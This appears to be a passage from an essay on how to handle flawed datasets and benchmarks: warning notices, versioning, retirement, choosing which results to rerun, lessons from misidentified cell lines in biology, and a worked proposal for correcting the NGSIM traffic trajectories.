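Issuing a warning takes almost no effort, so it should come first, even if nobody yet knows how large the errors are. It may not change much by itself. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a 2007 collection of photographs for testing face recognition. In 2019, its makers added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues nevertheless identified four commercial systems that were advertised using their results on it.

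Annotation leaves the data unchanged, so results remain comparable. In their audit of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues recorded whether each fault was in the question, the explanation or the answer, and sorted the faults into 19 types. For questions they could not settle, they noted what kind of expert would be needed. Users can then leave out the doubtful questions or report results on them separately. The maintainers of a trajectory dataset could likewise flag every stretch near a camera boundary.

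Correcting a dataset changes it, so people need to know which version a result comes from. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that repositories assign a new version number whenever a data file changes and document what changed. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version given next to the benchmark's name wherever the name appears. They also suggest that if a developer tested a model before the date of the change, readers should assume the test used the old version.

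Corrections should also preserve what each item tests, as those by Zhai and colleagues did, because otherwise the new version would test something different under the same name.

A dataset must be replaced when no calculation can recover the true values, as with the small speed changes that NGSIM's software erased. Replacement takes a lot of work, but it can improve more than accuracy. Coifman and Li, for example, tracked the I-80 vehicles over a distance 14% longer than in the original dataset.

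A field can retire a flawed dataset, meaning that people stop using it for new work, without deleting it. OpenAI, for example, has asked developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified. In *Deprecate datasets*, LNDS, Luxembourg's national data service, advises managers to mark outdated datasets as unsuitable for new analyses but keep them visible for reference. Deletion can be right when the data harm the people in them, as a collection of faces might. But an archived dataset with wrong vehicle positions harms no one, and anyone who wants to check an old result will need it.

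A steward can also retire part of a dataset. San Joaquin and colleagues cite the finding that 57% of the questions examined in MMLU's virology section had errors, far more than in the exam as a whole. It would make sense to drop that section and correct the rest. The paper doesn't set an error rate at which a benchmark should be retired, which seems right, because the tolerable rate depends on what people want to conclude from the score.

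### What the notice should contain

Luccioni and colleagues examined six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut down. Only in the case of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, did the makers publicly ask researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. For future cases, Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report with six parts:

1. The reasons for the decision.
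2. A plan for carrying it out, which includes the derived datasets that are affected.
3. A way to appeal, with a contact person.
4. A timetable.
5. Rules for who may still use the data, and for what.
6. A publication check, in which conferences make authors confirm that they have not used withdrawn datasets.

The report would stay at the dataset's DOI, and a large conference or professional body would keep a central list of these reports. This would require a change of habit, since one cited study found DOIs for only about 3% of computer vision datasets.

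The framework deals mainly with privacy and offensive content. For measurement errors, a notice also needs to give the size and direction of the errors so that users can judge how their results are affected. San Joaquin and colleagues add another useful item, guidance on how to interpret results already published.

Some datasets no longer have anyone to write a notice. San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies or industry groups write one, and the dataset's makers could appeal. They suggest, for example, that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of unsuitable dangerous-capability benchmarks. Under this proposal, which is not current law, companies would then have to update their published model reports by a deadline.

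Conferences could enforce much of this when they review papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had ethics guidelines on the use of datasets by 2021. Peng and colleagues urged organisers to also require authors to check whether a dataset had been withdrawn. How well such a check works depends on who verifies the authors' answers, and biology has more experience with this.

### Which results to rerun first

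Nobody will repeat hundreds of studies, so a field has to choose. For each result that depends on the flawed data, a reviewer can ask how far the result is from the point where the conclusion would change. This distance is the margin of the claim. The reviewer then proceeds as follows:

1. Work out the direction of the error. If the errors can only have weakened the claim, it stands.
2. Otherwise, estimate the largest shift in the claim's favour that the errors could have caused. If it is smaller than the margin, the claim stands, and the reviewer publishes the calculation.
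3. If the shift could exceed the margin, or nobody can put a limit on it, the result needs a rerun.
4. Start with the most influential of these results.
5. Publish every outcome, including those that do not change.

The table applies the rule to made-up claims, using two formulas from earlier. Wrong labels can change the gap between two models by at most twice the share of labels that are wrong, and unsolvable tasks reduce a score by the share of tasks that are unsolvable.

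| Claim | Margin | Largest shift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A leads model B by 11 points, with 5% wrong labels | 11 points | 10 points | Stands |
| Model A leads model B by 3 points, with 2% wrong labels | 3 points | 4 points | Rerun |
| A model scores 45% on a test of a dangerous skill, below the limit of 60%, and 20% of the tasks are unsolvable | 15 points | 11 points | Stands |
| The same, but 30% of the tasks are unsolvable | 15 points | 19 points | Rerun |
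| A model scores 65%, above the limit of 60%, and some tasks are unsolvable | 5 points | None in the claim's favour | Stands |

In the fourth case, the model solved 45 of the 70 sound tasks, or 64%, so it may already have the dangerous skill.

The most influential results are those people use to decide whether a system is safe enough for the public. The next most influential are those whose numbers other researchers reuse, such as a calibrated preferred gap, because one rerun can correct many later studies. Citation counts are a poor measure of influence because many citations are only a courtesy.

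The effort a correction takes also matters. If a developer has saved a model's answers, rescoring them with a corrected answer key takes minutes. If the question itself has changed, the model has to answer it again. San Joaquin and colleagues note that this is still much easier than replacing training data, which requires training the model again.

The last step of the rule is easy to neglect. Suppose researchers rerun 20 studies and 3 conclusions change. If journals publish all 3 but only 2 of the 17 that held up, readers will see 3 failures in 5 reruns and think 60% of the conclusions changed, when only 15% did.

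### What biologists learned from misidentified cells

A cell line is a culture of cells that divides indefinitely, so laboratories can share it and treat it as a standard. The first human cell line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951. If a few HeLa cells get into another culture, they can take it over, and the laboratory may go on studying cervical cancer cells in the belief that they are, for example, liver cells.

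In the late 1960s, the geneticist Stanley Gartler showed that nearly twenty supposedly different cell lines had been misidentified. Walter Nelson-Rees later exposed dozens more. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, colleagues reacted to both men with disbelief and resentment.

To estimate how many papers were affected, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers on 451 cell lines that are known to be misidentified and have no known genuine stock. They found 32,755 papers, which other papers had cited about half a million times. More than half of the 32,755 had appeared since 2000, long after the problem was well known. Up to a tenth may be false hits, but the search also missed many papers that name their cells only in the main text.

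Case studies of misidentified cell lines suggest that many researchers never hear of a correction. In 2001, the prostate cancer line ALVA-31 was found to be the same as another, PC-3. Afterwards, 20 papers used ALVA-31, and only two mentioned the discovery. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 cells to check that the effect was not limited to one cell type, but both were the same line. A traffic researcher makes a similar mistake by using the reconstructed NGSIM files to confirm a result from the original ones.

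Biologists have tried several remedies for misidentified cell lines. In 2010, they set up a public register, which a volunteer committee has maintained since 2012. By June 2021 it had 576 entries. Announcements alone can fail to stop researchers from using a flawed line. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that eight lines used to study cancer of the upper throat contain HeLa cells, and that the number of papers using them was still growing as of January 2024.

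A stricter remedy is to require authors to prove the identity of their cells. The *International Journal of Cancer* has done this since 2010, and *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. For each human cell line, authors must submit a genetic test no more than three years old, which a staff member checks before the paper goes to reviewers. The editors had asked other leading journals and funding agencies to adopt the requirement together, but the others declined, saying this was the responsibility of authors and reviewers. Many journals later introduced milder rules.

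Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 papers with 4,138 human cell lines. At least 216 of the lines (5.2%) were misidentified, even though authors knew the journal would check. A public database now lists 126 of the 216 as false lines without genuine stock. Looking up the name would therefore catch more than half, but only a test could reveal most of the others.

The rule kept bad data out of that journal, but much of it was still published elsewhere. Souren and colleagues followed 63 papers that the journal had rejected for serious cell line problems. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 still contained the data from the wrong cells, although the editors had told the authors what was wrong. In five cases, the authors had only renamed the cells.

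A German cell bank tested 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that it received between 1990 and 2014. The share of contaminated lines fell from 15% to 6% among those from their original makers or certified banks, but stayed between 14% and 18% among those that laboratories had passed on to each other. This is a good reason to get a standard from its source, although it doesn't prove that testing caused the improvement. Papers that give a permanent identifier for each cell line also contain fewer problematic lines. This may be because authors see a warning when they look up a problematic line's identifier, although careful authors may also be more likely to use identifiers.

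The same approach should work for datasets. The warning would appear at a step that users cannot skip, such as the download or the page with the official citation, and several journals would apply the same check. Datasets are also easier to check than cells, because a program can calculate a short code from a file, called a checksum, and anyone can compare it with the code of the official version in seconds, for free.

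For published papers, Horbach and Halffman recommend a short notice beside each one that names the cells the study really used and leaves the interpretation to the reader. They oppose mass retractions because nearly all the mistakes were honest, some researchers have more than a hundred affected papers, and the measurements may still be valid for the cells actually used. Retraction makes sense only where the error led to a seriously false conclusion. This approach would also be fair for results that depend on flawed datasets in traffic research and machine learning.

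### Objections

Corrected labels are often contested too, and the people who correct a benchmark may have an interest in the outcome. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3-Max-Thinking was one of those they tested on the corrected exam. There is no sign that the corrections favoured Qwen, since it gained 8.2 points and the average gain among the seven models with detailed results was 9.0. A steward should still publish the old label, the new label and the individual votes, so that readers can see which conclusions hold under both sets of labels.

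New versions also make results harder to compare with earlier work. Researchers can't convert old scores by adding a fixed number of points, since the gains on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 7.8 to 11.5. But the steward can run a few well-known models on both versions and publish the pairs of scores, as Zhai and colleagues did. Authors could report scores on both versions for a year or two, after which the old one would be of only historical interest.

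The complaint that reruns earn little credit is harder to answer. Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets is already undervalued and that a duty to maintain them might put people off. One partial solution is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher would then get a publication even if the old result held up. Agencies that fund a dataset could also set aside money for checking it. Neither would help much if hiring committees continue to value only new results.

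Some researchers will reply that noisy data can still rank systems correctly, and they are often right. FollowNet compares five driver models: two neural networks, a program that learns by trial and error, and two conventional formulas. By the error in the predicted gap, their order on the I-80 episodes is exactly the same as on recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's self-driving cars. The errors in the I-80 data evidently did not scramble it. (On highD, the drone recordings from Germany, the order is different, perhaps because traffic there is faster.)

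A safety claim usually needs more than a ranking, however. On the I-80 episodes, one neural network crashed five times and the other once. A false surge at a camera boundary could plausibly cause or prevent a crash or two, which would hardly affect the average error but noticeably change the crash rate. The crash counts therefore need a rerun, even though the ranking can stand.

### The procedure applied to NGSIM

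The U.S. Department of Transportation's catalogue record for NGSIM lists FHWA as the publisher and gives an email address at the department's Intelligent Transportation Systems Joint Program Office for questions. The record has a modification date but no version number or list of changes, so a user cannot tell whether the trajectories themselves have changed.

If FHWA doesn't act, others can publish a corrected version of NGSIM. Its licence allows this as long as they credit the source and use the same licence. A journal or professional society could also publish the warning, as San Joaquin and colleagues suggest for abandoned benchmarks.

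It would be a mistake to retire the whole dataset. The videos are still valuable, and the original files are necessary for checking old studies. FHWA should warn users about all four sites now and recommend the re-extracted trajectories for the first I-80 period. The notice on the download page could read:

> In the I-80 trajectories, each vehicle appears to jump forward by 1 to 4 metres at six places, about 12 metres in total, because the camera views overlap. Distances also differ in scale by up to 5% between neighbouring cameras. These errors distort speeds, accelerations and gaps, and smoothing does not remove them. The original files are therefore unsuitable for measuring near misses or hard braking. For 4:00 to 4:15 p.m., researchers should instead use the trajectories that Coifman and Li measured again from the video. The later I-80 periods probably have the same errors. Nobody has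 measured the camera overlaps at the other sites. Publications should state the site, period and version.

The right version to cite depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Version | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds, gaps or TTC, first I-80 period | Re-extracted | Less reliable in the views of cameras 1, 2 and 7 |
| Timing of lane changes, first I-80 period | Re-extracted or original | Both use the original sideways positions |
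| Average speeds over large blocks of road, first I-80 period | Re-extracted or reconstructed | The reconstruction still counts some road twice |
| Other I-80 periods and other sites | Original | Check the decisive moments in the video |
| Repeating an old study exactly | The version it used | Not evidence for a new safety claim |

Authors who smooth the data should also describe the filter. "We used NGSIM" is no more precise than "we used liver cells".

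The first result to rerun is the comparison between human drivers and Zhu and colleagues' driving program. Near misses occurred in about 35% of episodes for people and 8% for the program, so more than three quarters of the human near misses would have to be false for the program's advantage to disappear. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from the published numbers. The rerun needs no new recordings, but someone would have to recalculate the human figure and let the trained program drive behind the same re-extracted cars. The program would need retraining only if the 7-second danger threshold also changed noticeably.

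The next step is to update FollowNet's I-80 episodes, because other researchers will build on them. Chen and colleagues could draw new episodes from the re-extracted trajectories and release them as a second version, preferably with each car's position on the road. They report results separately for each dataset, so only the figures for I-80, which makes up just 2.4% of the benchmark, would change.

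The simulated drivers that learned from NGSIM would take more work to redo, so it would be sensible to first compare their behaviour with recordings from another source, such as highD. If they brake and follow other cars much as real drivers do in similar traffic, that supports the original claim of realism. If not, O'Kelly and colleagues' estimate of dangerous runs needs a new traffic model as well as new data.

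Results from US 101, such as Huang and colleagues' crash rates, cannot be recomputed yet because no one has measured the corrections needed. Someone first has to apply Coifman and Li's test for camera overlaps to the US 101 video, which FHWA still provides. Two other findings need no rerun, because the attacks on prediction models also work on data from other cameras, and Wu and colleagues' model also outperforms the others there.
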